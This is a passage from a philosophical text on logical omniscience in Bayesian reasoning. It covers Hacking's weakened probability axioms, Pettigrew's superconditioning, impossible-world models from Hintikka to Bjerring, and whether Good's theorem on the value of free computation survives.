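This change would achieve nothing if people automatically knew every consequence of what they know, because a bettor who knew the definition of pi would then know the digit. Hacking therefore denied that knowledge is closed under modus ponens, the rule for inferring q from p and "if p then q". A person may know p, know "if p then q" and know that modus ponens is valid, yet not know q, because they have never put these facts together. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, report that Hacking refused to add any closure condition, for fear of coming too close to omniscience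 again.

His weakened axioms are:

- No credence is negative.
- If a person knows that a sentence is true, they give it credence 1.
- If a person knows that two sentences are not both true, their credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences in the two.

A student may therefore give Peirce's Law a credence of 0.6 until she has drawn up its truth table. She then knows that the law is true and must give it credence 1.

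Hacking also changed the Dutch book argument so that the bookmaker can know only what the bettor knows. Suppose a bettor knows that two numbers, L and M, are not both prime. The bettor gives "L is prime" and "M is prime" a credence of 0.3 each, but gives "L or M is prime" a credence of 0.5. The bookmaker sells the bettor two tickets for 30 cents each, one that pays $1 if L is prime and one that pays $1 if M is prime. The bookmaker also buys from the bettor, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if either number is prime. If one of the numbers is prime, the bookmaker pays out $1 and collects $1. If neither is, no ticket pays. The bookmaker gains 10 cents either way, and needs to know only that L and M are not both prime.

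Hacking proved that bettors must obey the weakened axioms to be safe from such a bookmaker. A bettor who gives each possible value of a digit of pi a credence of 1/10 is therefore safe from a bookmaker who does not know the digit.

### The dynamic assumption

The weakened axioms apply to credences at a single time. Good's theorem also needs an assumption about how a person will change their credences, and Hacking found a gap here in the whole theory of personal probability. The Dutch book argument justifies c(A and E) / c(E) as the fair price of a $1 bet on A that both sides agree to before they know whether E is true, and that the bookmaker cancels if E is false. The argument does not show that someone who then learns E should adopt this number as their new credence in A. Hacking called this claim the "dynamic assumption" and said that no personalist argument supported it.

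Philosophers have since offered several arguments for conditionalising. Pettigrew cites David Lewis's proof that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who plans to update in some other way, by making some bets with them before they learn something and others afterwards. He also cites Peter Brown's 1976 proof that people expect to make their best later decisions by conditionalising. Both arguments work for personal possibilities if the person already has a credence in each thing they might learn.

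### When thinking is worth its cost

A theory that lets people be ignorant of whatever they have not worked out may seem to excuse them from thinking. Hacking raised this objection himself and replied that a person who does not think may be passing up a profit.

His example is a bettor faced with a problem in binary arithmetic. The bettor's expected gain is 80 cents from guessing, or $2.40 before costs from calculating the answer first. Each step of the calculation costs 25 cents. The $1.60 difference covers six steps ($1.50) but not seven ($1.75), so the bettor should calculate if the answer is at most six steps away.

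The rule is more complicated if the bettor doesn't know how long the calculation is. Suppose it will take either four steps or ten, with equal probability. If it takes four, the steps cost $1 and the bettor ends up 60 cents better off than if they had guessed. If it takes ten, the steps cost $2.50 and the bettor ends up 90 cents worse off. On average the calculation loses 15 cents, so the bettor should not start. But a bettor who has already taken four steps without finishing should continue, because the remaining six cost $1.50 and will still bring $1.60.

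Pettigrew generalises Hacking's answer by saying that people ought to do a piece of reasoning if the information is worth more to them than the effort of getting it. Anyone who knows a little logic can see almost at once that "not (A or B)" implies "not A", so they have no good excuse for doubting it. A logic teacher can check De Morgan's laws, which relate "and", "or" and "not", without effort, but a new student has to work at them. Doubting these laws may therefore be irrational for the teacher and reasonable for the student, so the account doesn't require anyone to decide which logical truths are obvious.

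This rule would still excuse ignorance that affects no decision. Pettigrew therefore adds an accuracy version of Good's theorem, on which free information lowers a person's expected inaccuracy whenever it might change their credences. How much effort a person should put into being accurate depends on how much they value accuracy compared with money and time.

Pettigrew concludes that a reasoner with no limits on time or memory ought to be logically omniscient, because it gives up nothing by doing all this thinking. He is discussing propositional logic, in which a finite truth table can settle any question. The conclusion does not extend to first-order logic, where computation cannot settle every question even with unlimited time and memory.

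Personal possibility also removes one of the two threats of paradox behind Savage's worry about the cost of thinking. A bettor no longer needs to estimate the cost exactly, because they can be unsure how many steps a calculation takes, just as they can be unsure of its result.

The other threat, the endless regress of costs, is harder to remove. Dividing $1.60 by 25 cents is itself a calculation, and the bettor could ask whether it is worth doing, and then whether that question is worth asking. One reply is that the rule sets a standard for judging people, and they can meet it without applying it. A bettor who calculates out of habit when the sum is short does what the rule requires without weighing anything. The regress is also limited, because weighing can't improve the bettor's prospects by more than $1.60. If each round costs something, only finitely many rounds can be worthwhile. But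 the bettor may still stop in the wrong place, and checking would also cost something.

### Credences as weighted averages

Pettigrew restates Hacking's theory in terms of worlds. A world is personally possible for someone if nothing they have seen, heard or worked out has ruled it out. This definition does not depend on what the person knows or believes. Every sentence the person has a credence in is either true or false at each world, but the worlds need not obey the laws of logic.

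Each world gives every sentence the value 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false. Pettigrew requires a person's credences to be a weighted average of these values over the personally possible worlds, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. By a theorem of de Finetti's, a bookmaker can make a person lose money in every personally possible world exactly when their credences violate this requirement.

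The rule becomes stricter as a person learns more. For example, a person might have credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B".

- Before the person has looked at what C says, all eight combinations of true and false are possible. Any credences are allowed, even 0.6 in A and 0.3 in C.
- Once the person sees that C means "A or B", only four combinations remain. The credence in C must now be at least as high as the credence in A and the credence in B, and no higher than their sum.
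- If the person then works out that A and B cannot both be true, three combinations remain, and the credence in C must equal the sum.

The person may have had no sentence for what they learned at either step. In other cases a sentence is essential. Einstein's equations of gravitation, H, entail a small shift in the orbit of Mercury, E, which astronomers had already observed. Discovering this entailment made H more credible. Suppose a physicist has credences only in H and E, and is certain of E. The entailment rules out worlds in which H is true and E is false, but these worlds already have zero weight, so learning of it changes nothing. The physicist also needs a credence in "H entails E". For example, if this credence is 0.5 and the credence in H is 0.4, the credence in H might rise to 0.6 on learning that the entailment holds and fall to 0.2 on learning that it does not.

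One objection is that this account still requires a kind of omniscience. People no longer have to be certain of every logical truth, but they do have to be certain of whatever is true in all their personally possible worlds, and they might not notice that a sentence is true in all of them. Pettigrew replies that this happens only when the person's own thinking has ruled out every world in which the sentence is false, and that a person can't rule out all those worlds without realising it.

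The reply is unconvincing when a conclusion rests on several separate pieces of thinking. Suppose someone checks on Monday that A₁ implies A₂, on Tuesday that A₂ implies A₃, and so on through a long calculation. Together, these checks rule out every world in which the first line is true and the last is false. Pettigrew's rule and Hacking's third axiom then both require the person to be at least as confident of the last line as of the first, even if the person has never combined the checks and so may not know that the first line implies the last.

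This is less demanding if the person has a little doubt about each step. If they are certain of the first line and give each of 1,000 steps a 0.0001 chance of leading from truth to falsehood, their credence in the last line only has to be at least 1 − 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.9.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, worries that rules of this kind forbid nothing. He criticizes a similar theory by Robbie Williams, in which a world is possible for a person if, as far as that person is concerned, it might be actual. Suppose someone gives rain a credence of 1/2, snow 1/2, and "rain or snow" 3/4. They seem to have broken the addition rule, but we can always suppose they think it might both rain and snow. Dogramaci thinks we should always prefer this kind of explanation, in which case nobody can break the rule.

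Pettigrew answers that even if each sentence could be false for all some person knows, it doesn't follow that every person may doubt every sentence. He has, for example, proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", and so has ruled out all the worlds in which this fails. If a mental slip left him with a credence of 0.5 in this implication, he would be breaking the rule. This answer requires there to be a fact, independent of a person's credences, about which worlds they have ruled out. Pettigrew suggests that a person might rule out worlds by using a reliable process, but he does not commit to this account.

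### Updating on a result

Pettigrew calls his updating rule superconditioning. It extends conditionalisation to results for which the person has no sentence. The person starts with a set of weights on worlds that fits their credences. A result E rules out some of the worlds, and the new credence in any sentence X is

(weight of the remaining worlds in which X is true) / (weight of all the remaining worlds).

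In his example, a person is about to complete a truth table that will show whether A and B are both true. The person has credences in A, B and "A or B", and understands what "A or B" means, but has no credence in "A and B".

| A | B | A or B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 2/12 |
| True | False | True | 1/12 |
| False | True | True | 6/12 |
| False | False | False | 3/12 |

These weights give the following credences.

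| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the table | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| After "both true" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After "not both true" | 1/10 | 3/5 | 7/10 |

The result "both true" has weight 1/6 and "not both true" has weight 5/6, so the expected later credences are:

- A: 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/4
- B: 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 3/5 = 2/3
- A or B: 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 7/10 = 3/4

The martingale property therefore holds for all three sentences. Completing the truth table can also be worth money. Suppose a ticket costs 20 cents and pays $1 if A is true. If the person buys it now, they expect to gain 5 cents. If they complete the table first, they will buy the ticket only if the result is "both true", in which case they are sure to gain 80 cents. Their expected gain is then 80/6, or about 13.3 cents, so the table is worth about 8.3 cents.

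Reflection also holds if the person has a credence in each possible result and will become certain of whichever one occurs. The proof is much like Huttegger's route from the martingale property to reflection, but it starts from a weaker principle. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, call this principle weak General Reflection. It requires only that present credences be some weighted average of the possible later ones. After a result occurs, the person's credence in it is 1 and their credence in every other result is 0, so the weight on the credences that follow a result must equal the present credence in that result.

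Staffel and De Bona find a weakness in Pettigrew's argument for superconditioning, which would matter to anyone who trusts a faulty program. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "X and E". Their credence in X given E is then 0.5, but they plan to move to 0.4 on learning E. A bookmaker can exploit this plan with three bets:

- The person pays 40 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if X and E are both true.
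- The person pays 8 cents for a ticket that returns 40 cents if E is false.
- If the person becomes certain of E, they sell the bookmaker a $1 ticket on X for 40 cents.

If E is true, the two $1 tickets cancel out and the person loses 8 cents. If E is false and the person does not come to believe it, they also lose 8 cents. But if a bug makes them certain of E when it is false, they lose 68 cents if X is true and gain 32 cents if X is false, so a loss is no longer guaranteed.

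Pettigrew's argument covers only worlds that the person has not ruled out, so it does not apply to this case. Michael Rescorla had fixed the same problem for ordinary conditionalisation by having the bookmaker cancel the last bet if E is false, which restores the sure loss of 8 cents. Staffel and De Bona's argument for superconditioning covers every world, including those the person has wrongly ruled out. It shows how best to respond to a false certainty, but it doesn't extend Good's theorem to faulty programs, because that theorem assumes that the result is true.

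### Whether free logic is safe by every set of weights

In the truth-table example, only one set of weights fits the credences. The weight of the world where A and B are both true appears twice in c(A) + c(B) and once in c(A or B), so it must be 1/4 + 2/3 − 3/4 = 1/6. The other weights follow from this one.

Suppose the person hasn't assigned a credence to "A or B", but still gives A a credence of 1/4 and B a credence of 2/3. The weight of "both true", x, can then be anything from 0 to 1/4. If the person keeps the same plan for updating, they will still buy the 20-cent ticket on A only if the result is "both true". For a given x, waiting for the result has an expected gain of 80x cents, compared with 5 cents for buying now.

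| Weight of "both true" | Expected later credence in A | Value of the free truth table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −5 cents |
| 1/16 | about 0.16 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 0.25 | about 8.3 cents |
| 1/4 | 0.325 | 15 cents |

The martingale property holds only for x = 1/6, the weight behind the plan. If x is below 1/16, the person would do better to ignore the free truth table. Pettigrew states a general version of Good's theorem for people whose credences fit many sets of weights, but it holds only if we judge a plan by the weights that produced it. His theorem about accuracy has the same limitation. For example, if x is 0, the expected squared inaccuracy of the credence in A rises from 0.1875 without the table to 0.21 with it.

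This weakens the answer to the charge of laziness. Pettigrew proposes that a person's credences mandate an option if it has the highest expected utility under every set of weights that fits those credences. By this standard, the person has no duty to complete the truth table, even though doing so is free and bears directly on a bet they are about to make.

One remedy is to form a credence in "A and B", which settles the value of x, and then make a plan based on that value. Good's theorem then applies in its ordinary form. Another is to respond more cautiously and keep a credence of 1/4 in A after seeing "not both true". The person will then buy the 20-cent ticket whatever the table shows, so the table is worth nothing but does no harm under any set of weights. This is like ignoring a search that finds nothing, which was safe in a decision that depended on a single question.

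### Rules for the reasoning itself

Dogramaci keeps Hacking's idea that credences should respect what a person knows, but extends it to whatever the person is in a position to know, so nobody can escape his rules by refusing to draw an easy conclusion. The rules apply only to questions that the person is considering or ought to consider. In an example he takes from David Christensen, a hiker knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one. She ought to conclude that she is in danger, but she need not have any view on Fermat's Last Theorem.

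Dogramaci also proposes rules for changing credences. If a person is more confident of p than of q, and can know that p implies q, they must raise their credence in q or lower their credence in p. This rule does not determine which credence should change or by how much, so a person can obey it and still break the martingale property. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in p and 0.5 in q, and runs a free program to find out whether p implies q, with each answer equally likely. They plan to raise their credence in q to 0.8 if the answer is yes and leave it alone if the answer is no. Their expected later credence in q is 0.65, which is higher than their current credence of 0.5. To keep the martingale property, they would also have to lower their credence in q to 0.2 if the answer is no.

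Skipper and Bjerring object that nothing in Hacking's theory reflects people's ability to reason. They take up Ellery Eells's criticism that if the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor, a bettor who is unaware of even a glaring incoherence in their credences counts as rational. Pettigrew can criticise this bettor for not taking the trouble to find the incoherence, but he offers no account of which inferences people are able to make.

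Skipper and Bjerring model reasoning by counting steps. In their model, any set of sentences can be a world, even if it is incomplete or contradictory. When a person reasons, they can add to any world a sentence that follows from those already there within a limited number of simple steps. Each world keeps its probability. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain can therefore reach a credence of at least 0.7 in "rain or snow" in one step.

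This describes competence well, but it breaks the martingale property. Reasoning adds sentences to worlds and never removes a sentence or a world, so it can raise credences but not lower them. Suppose "rain or snow" is not yet in any of the person's worlds, so its credence is 0, but the person can foresee that one step of reasoning will raise it to 0.7. If they treated these credences as betting prices, they would give away a $1 ticket on "rain or snow" and then pay up to 70 cents to get it back. Pettigrew considers the two theories complementary, with theirs explaining how people reach a logical truth and his explaining how they should then update. But in their theory, reasoning itself changes credences in ways that superconditioning does not allow.

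### When the language changes

The proof of reflection assumes that the person has credences in the same sentences before and after the computation. But people who do mathematics often introduce new terms and ask new questions. Pettigrew points out that adding a sentence increases the number of personally possible worlds, because the person has yet to find out how it relates to the other sentences. Superconditioning covers only learning that rules worlds out, so it does not cover adding a sentence.

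Suppose a person gives A and B a credence of 1/2 each and regards them as unrelated, so each of the four combinations of truth values has weight 1/4. A bookmaker introduces a new sentence, C, without saying what it means. The person keeps their old credences, gives C a credence of 0.9, and treats it as unrelated to A and B. The bookmaker then reveals that C is short for "A or B".

By Pettigrew's rule, this rules out every world in which C and "A or B" have different truth values. Of the four remaining worlds, the three in which A or B is true each have a weight of 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225, and the one in which neither is true has a weight of 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025. The total is 0.7. A is true in two of those three worlds, so the new credence in A is 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64.

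The person has learned only an abbreviation. All four combinations of A and B are still possible, so nothing they could have said in the old language explains why their credence in A rose. The bookmaker could have bought a $1 ticket on A from them for 50 cents at the start and could now sell it back for 64 cents. If the person had given C a credence of 0.1, the bookmaker could have defined C as "neither A nor B" and made the same profit. At the start, the person's credence in A, given that it will later be 0.64, is 1/2, so reflection fails.

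Conditioning on the report would prevent the loss. The bookmaker chose the definition to suit the person's credence in C, and would have made the same choice whether or not A was true, so the choice is no evidence about A. But this reasoning requires the person to have credences about which definition the bookmaker will choose. A simpler precaution is to give a sentence no credence until one knows what it means. This works for abbreviations, but a person can fully understand a new mathematical sentence and still have to work out how it relates to the old ones. Until that is worked out, Pettigrew's rules place almost no limits on the person's credence in it.

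## Impossible worlds as the space of alternatives

Philosophers who studied knowledge added impossible worlds to their models decades before Pettigrew used them for credences. From 1962 onwards, Hintikka held that a person knows a statement exactly when it is true in every world they cannot rule out. If all those worlds are logically possible, this analysis makes everyone logically omniscient. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, first published in 1975, Hintikka (1989) answered this objection by adding worlds that look possible to the person but are logically impossible.

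Hintikka drew on the urn models of the logician Veikko Rantala, which treat "some" and "every" as claims about drawing balls from an urn. In ordinary logic each ball goes back and the contents never change, but in an urn model somebody may add or remove balls between draws. The statements "some ball is red" and "whichever ball you draw first, no ball you draw next is red" contradict each other if the urn stays the same, but both are true of an urn from which somebody takes the red balls after the first draw. A person who never thinks more than one draw ahead cannot tell this changing urn from an ordinary one, so it is one of the apparent possibilities that surface information counts. Rantala later proposed a simpler kind of impossible world, a list that marks sentences true or false without having to obey any law of logic.

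Skipper and Bjerring turn Hintikka's idea into a theory of credence. As in Pettigrew's account, the worlds have weights that add up to 1, and a person's credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Suppose the axioms of arithmetic are true in all of a person's worlds, and a theorem is true in worlds with a total weight of 0.7. The person is certain of the axioms but has credence 0.7 in the theorem, and the remaining 0.3 of the weight is on impossible worlds.

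Some philosophers require impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic, such as intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not-A" for every A. Skipper and Bjerring object that this only replaces omniscience about one logic with omniscience about another. A weaker logic would not help model Savage's bettor, because intuitionists get the same digits of pi as everyone else. Representing the bettor's doubt about a digit requires worlds that can break any law.

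In an impossible world, "A and E" may be false even though A and E are both true, so the formula c(A and E) / c(E) no longer gives the credence in A given E. Suppose E is true in every world and A is true in half of them by weight, but "A and E" is true only in worlds with total weight 0.3. The formula gives 0.3 instead of 0.5. Skipper and Bjerring therefore define the credence in A given E as the weight of the worlds where both sentences are true, divided by the weight of the worlds where E is true.

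Elliott (2019), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, raises the related difficulty that most propositions built from possible and impossible worlds are inexpressible. With three sentences and no laws, there are eight worlds and 256 sets of worlds. Each sentence picks out one set, so only three of the 256 can be expressed, but a probability over the worlds nevertheless assigns a number to every set. This matters less for a bettor waiting for a program's output, since "the program prints 3" is a sentence.

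### Garber's new atomic sentences

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber constructed a similar space by changing the language instead of the worlds. He wanted to explain cases like Einstein's, in which a theory gains credibility when someone discovers that it entails a known fact.

Garber considered the rule that a person who learns that a hypothesis h implies some evidence e should raise their credence in e given h to 1, and then restore coherence. This rule does not determine whether h becomes more or less credible, and it changes nothing if e is already certain. He preferred to conditionalise on the sentence "h implies e", which requires a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in that sentence.

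To make room for such a credence, he treated probability theory as a calculator for one problem at a time, rather than as a model of a scientist with an ideal language for all of science. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem, including "h implies e", and treats each as a unit without internal structure. The possible states are all the ways of assigning true or false to these units. "h implies e" is therefore false in some states, and coherence allows any credence in it. If h does imply e, those states are in effect impossible worlds, though he did not call them that.

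The new sentence needs some connection with the old ones, or it could mean anything. Garber's condition is

c(A and B and "A implies B") = c(A and "A implies B").

The condition requires the person to give no credence to A and "A implies B" both being true while B is false. Garber proves that meeting it does not require logical omniscience, because some coherent credences satisfy it and still give every "A implies B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

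His numerical example has e certain, with these weights:

| | "h implies e" true | "h implies e" false |
|---|---|---|
| h true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The credence in h starts at 0.4. It rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 if the person learns that h implies e, and falls to 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 if they learn that it does not. The average is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.4, so the martingale property holds.

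The method also works for a bet on a digit of pi. If A is the definition of pi together with the rules of arithmetic, the added sentences are the ten of the form "A implies that the digit is n", one for each n from 0 to 9. A bettor who is certain of A, and certain that exactly one of the ten is true, can treat them as a partition and give each a credence of 1/10. By Garber's condition, learning that A implies that the digit is 5 raises the credence in "the digit is 5" to 1, which settles the bet.

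Skipper and Bjerring repeat Ellery Eells's objection that the user can still combine the units with "and", "or" and "not", and must be certain of every resulting tautology, however long. Garber accepts this. Where A implies B by propositional logic alone, his reasoner must be certain of "if A then B" but may doubt the separate unit "A implies B". He sees no contradiction, because a person can be sure that a sentence is true without being sure that it is logically valid. But then a bettor can doubt the digit only as long as the calculation is left out of the language. If the bettor entered the whole calculation as a propositional formula, they could no longer doubt the digit, just as they couldn't under Eisenstat's prior.

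### Worlds derived from choices

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, describes a choice between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1 and holds $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, the box holds $200 in every logically possible state, so it is equivalent to a gift of $200 in Savage's theory, and a person who prefers the $100 looks irrational.

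Lipman, an economist, saw three problems with simply adding impossible states to Savage's theory:

- Savage's theory requires a person to rank every assignment of consequences to states. For a bet on the first 10,000 digits there is one possible state, and each act is a single sum of money. Lipman counts at least 100,000 states after the enlargement, so a theory of limited reasoners would have them compare lists of 100,000 sums.
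- Some of the new states are very strange. In one of them multiplication works as usual but 200 times 1 is not 200.
- Savage's axioms require sensible preferences after any piece of news. One such piece would be that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a.

Lipman instead starts from what a person would choose after receiving each consistent set of information, and infers the worlds from those choices. Suppose someone who knows the definition of the square root of 2 takes the $100, but takes the box after also hearing what the 10,000th digit is. The two sets of information are logically equivalent. Lipman proves that a person who maximises expected utility over possible worlds must choose the same act after both, so a computed result could never change such a person's mind. The person in the example does change their mind, so they do not recognise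 the equivalence, and Lipman adds a world where the first set is true and the second is not.

The construction does not work for everyone. One set of information is at least as informative as a second if adding the second to it makes no difference to the person. Lipman proves that suitable worlds exist exactly when this relation is transitive and one set is at least as informative as a second whenever it is at least as informative as each sentence in the second. If some fairly mild further conditions also hold, the person's choices maximise expected utility over the enlarged space.

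Lipman points out that transitivity excludes people who run out of time. Someone may have time to get from I to J, or from J to K, but not from I to K. Savage's bettor, who could do any one step of the calculation but not all of them, is an example. The method suits people who miss certain implications no matter how they approach them.

A perfect logician may still violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that someone who would prefer one act to another after learning that an event happened, and also after learning that it didn't, should prefer that act before learning which. Lipman proves that, under mild conditions, we can still represent this logician as maximising expected utility by adding impossible worlds. Such a representation is therefore weak evidence that someone reasons well.

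### Good's proof on the larger space

The proof of Good's theorem works even if the worlds are inconsistent, because it requires only weights that add up to 1, a utility for each act at each world, and a list of outputs of which exactly one occurs at each world. Each world then appears under only one output, which is all the second line of the proof requires, and the remaining lines follow as before. Pettigrew states the theorem in this form.

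For example, a person who gives each possible digit a weight of 1/10 values Lipman's box at 0.9 × $200 = $180. If a free program printed the digit, they would take the $100 instead if it printed 1. Their expected payoff would rise to 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $100 = $190, so the program is worth $10 to them.

In a space without laws, the program prints both 3 and 5 in some worlds, and in others it prints 3 when the digit is 4. The outputs form a partition only if the person gives no weight to worlds where the program prints two answers, and they settle the bet only if the person gives no weight to worlds where it prints the wrong one. The proof also relies on three assumptions that are easy to grant for possible worlds but harder here.

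**Utilities at impossible worlds.** In Lipman's theory, an act's consequences at possible worlds are part of the problem, but its consequences at impossible worlds can be whatever makes the representation fit. As a result, the price a person puts on a box does not determine the value of a computation about what it holds. Suppose a person values the box at exactly $80. They may give weight 0.4 to its holding $200 and 0.6 to its being empty. They may equally give weight 0.7 to its holding $200 and 0.3 to impossible worlds where taking the box amounts to losing $200, since 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 200 is also 80. A free program that reveals which sort of world is actual lets them take the $100 instead in the bad worlds. The program is worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 − 100 = $40 under the first weights and 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 − 100 = $70 under the second.

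Lipman suggests looking for restrictions on these consequences. For simple bets, an obvious restriction is that the act yields, at each world, whatever the terms of the bet specify for the digit at that world. An empty box is an ordinary consequence, even if the digit that would make it empty is impossible. But the bettor must then give no weight to worlds where the digit is 1, the terms make the box empty, and it nevertheless holds $200. The restriction therefore requires the bettor to apply the terms of the bet perfectly, even if they can't calculate square roots perfectly.

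Lipman's theory also leaves out preferences given inconsistent information, such as the false news that the digit is 1. He does this to avoid cases like the three envelopes. Good's sum, however, includes a term for each output the person thinks possible, and calculating each term requires knowing what they would choose after getting that output.

**A space that stays fixed.** Good compares acting now with acting later over a single list of worlds, but new sentences lengthen the list. Considering whether to compute may lengthen it too. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, starts with a person who is unsure which act is best. A computation returns a result at each state, including the inconsistent ones, so the person can use it to eliminate states. But computations are new options, and the person may also be unsure about them, such as whether a calculator can handle the problem.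 This requires more states and more options, such as buying a book of algorithms, and the person may be unsure about those options too.

This is the regress that made Savage suspect a paradox. Lipman proves that the sequence of ever larger problems eventually stops growing, at a problem that already includes every way to resolve every uncertainty in it. Reaching that problem may require a transfinite sequence, which continues after infinitely many stages. In Lipman's account, the theorist works through this sequence to find the right description of the person's problem, and the person doesn't have to. A fixed space therefore exists in principle, though nobody needs to have it in mind.

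To work out the expected benefit of a computation, a person has to know which worlds have weight, what the program prints in each, and which act they will choose after each output. They also have to do the sums correctly. This is manageable for ten digits, but a thousand sentences with no laws connecting them have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of truth values. In his 1999 paper, Lipman assumes only that the theorist knows how the person would respond to each piece of information. The theorist may then be able to calculate the value of a computation even if the person cannot, in which case that value cannot guide the person's decision about whether to compute.

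### Banning the obvious contradictions

A space that includes every impossible world describes a reasoner who may fail to see that "it is raining and it is not raining" is false. The philosopher David Lewis, however, wrote to the logician Graham Priest that he considered subtly impossible situations and rejected those that led to blatant impossibilities, but said he did not understand how to distinguish the subtle from the blatant. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring proves that no such distinction exists among worlds that settle every question.

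Bjerring counts a set of sentences as blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of a basic inference rule exposes a contradiction. Consider these four sentences:

- A
- B
- If A, then if B then C
- Not-C

These sentences are subtly inconsistent, because it takes two steps to show the inconsistency. If they are all true in a world where every sentence or its negation is true, then either "if B then C" or its negation is also true there. In the first case, B and not-C contradict "if B then C" in one step. In the second case, A and the third sentence contradict its negation in one step. Either way, the world is blatantly impossible.

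The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a world settles every sentence and respects the truth tables for "not" and "if". Its atomic sentences then determine which other sentences are true, so the world is logically possible. An impossible world must therefore violate a truth table somewhere, and because it settles every sentence, a contradiction follows in one step. Banning blatantly impossible worlds therefore bans all impossible worlds. Bjerring proves this for propositional logic and expects similar results for stronger logics.

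If a world assigns a truth value to every statement and the millionth digit of pi is 3 there, it also assigns a truth value to each line of the calculation and must get some small sum wrong. If the bettor gives no weight to worlds with such errors, all the weight goes to worlds where the digit is 5. The bettor is then omniscient again, so the program has no value to them.

The result does not apply to worlds that leave some questions open. The four sentences can form a world by themselves if it includes neither "if B then C" nor its negation. Bjerring does not rule out this solution but doubts that it is easy, since a world that is too sparse does not even include "if A then A". For a bet, a world could specify the digit and the payoff but not the calculation. Skipper and Bjerring show that such a world cannot include every obvious consequence of what it already contains, because a chain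 of obvious steps would bring in the whole calculation.

The philosopher Mark Jago replied that the difference between trivial and non-trivial inferences is vague. A rational person who does not see everything that follows from their beliefs must miss some trivial step, just as removing grains from a heap must at some point leave no heap. But there is no definite step that the person misses, so nobody can correctly accuse them of missing a particular one.

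Credences allow something similar without vagueness, because small doubts about the steps of a long calculation add up. If each of 1,000 blatantly impossible worlds has a weight of 0.0009 and goes wrong at a different step, the bettor can have credence 0.9991 in every small sum but only 1/10 in the true digit. Bjerring's result therefore rules out complete certainty about every obvious step, which is less of a loss for a theory of credence than for a theory of knowledge.

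Bjerring and Skipper's own reply is the step-counting model described earlier, which treats competence as a feature of the agent's reasoning rather than of the worlds. *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* developed the model for belief, and they later extended it to credences. An agent who can get from A to B in n steps, and from B to C in n steps, may not be able to get from A to C in n steps, so being competent at n-step reasoning does not make the agent logically omniscient.

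Jago and Francesco Berto objected that this theory covers what people can infer but not what they ought to infer. Skipper and Bjerring replied that a person who drew every inference within reach would fill their mind with trivialities, and that a theory of rational credence doesn't have to specify which inferences a person should draw, just as it doesn't have to specify which experiments they should run. Good's theorem would be a natural guide to both choices, but it doesn't apply to reasoning as Skipper and Bjerring model it, because such reasoning never discards a world and so breaks the martingale property. The theorem applies only if thinking eliminates impossible worlds, as it does in Lipman's 1991 model.

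### A true clue that loses a winning bet

If a reasoner has coherent weights on a fixed set of worlds, knows those weights, and eliminates worlds correctly, then no free computation has negative value by those weights. But most or all of the weight may be on worlds that could not exist, so it is fair to ask how much this guarantee is worth.

Let L and s be statements of arithmetic. The reasoner has credence 0.5 in L, credence 0.3 in s given L, and credence 0.9 in s given not-L. The reasoner's credence in s is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. The reasoner can bet $1 at even odds on or against s. Before betting, the reasoner can run a program for free that determines whether L is true.

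Without the program, the reasoner bets on s and expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = $0.20. If the program shows that L is true, they will bet against s and expect to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = $0.40. If it shows that L is false, they will bet on s and expect to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = $0.80. The average of these two gains is $0.60, so the program is worth 0.60 − 0.20 = $0.40.

| World | Weight | Gain without the program | Gain with the program | Difference |
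|---|---|---|---|---|
| L true, s true | 0.15 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| L true, s false | 0.35 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| L false, s true | 0.45 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| L false, s false | 0.05 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Now suppose arithmetic makes both L and s true. The reasoner would have won $1 by betting at once. Instead they run the program, learn that L is true, switch sides and lose $1. Since L and s are true in every logically possible world, the program costs the reasoner $2 in all of them. All of the expected benefit comes from the second row of the table, which describes something that could not happen.

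One can argue that this makes the guarantee empty. A true weather forecast can also lead someone to switch from a winning bet to a losing one, but the weather could have been different, and over many days the forecast will help as well as harm. L and s could not have been different, and repeating the bet would only repeat the loss. By the standard of the Dutch book argument, a choice is irrational if it does worse than an alternative in every possible world, and running this program is such a choice. The inequality also holds for any weights, even weights picked on a whim, so it cannot by itself be evidence that computing will do any good.

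A person can judge a decision only by the credences they have when they make it. "Do not compute L, because it will mislead you about s" is excellent advice, but only someone who already knows that s is true can give it, and anyone who knows that has no use for L. Similarly, the bookmaker had to know the digit of pi to be sure of beating the bettor. Pettigrew holds that being rational means doing the best one can as judged from one's own limited perspective, and the reasoner has not ruled out the world in the second row. In his 1991 paper, Lipman takes a similar view of prediction. He thinks we have to assume that people choose what looks best to them, however inaccurate their view of their situation. Good's theorem holds even for weights picked on a whim, just as it does for whimsical credences about the weather.

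This answer successfully defends the reasoner. Refusing the program would be unreasonable with these credences, and losing $2 does not show otherwise. But the answer does not make the $0.40 a forecast of what will actually happen.

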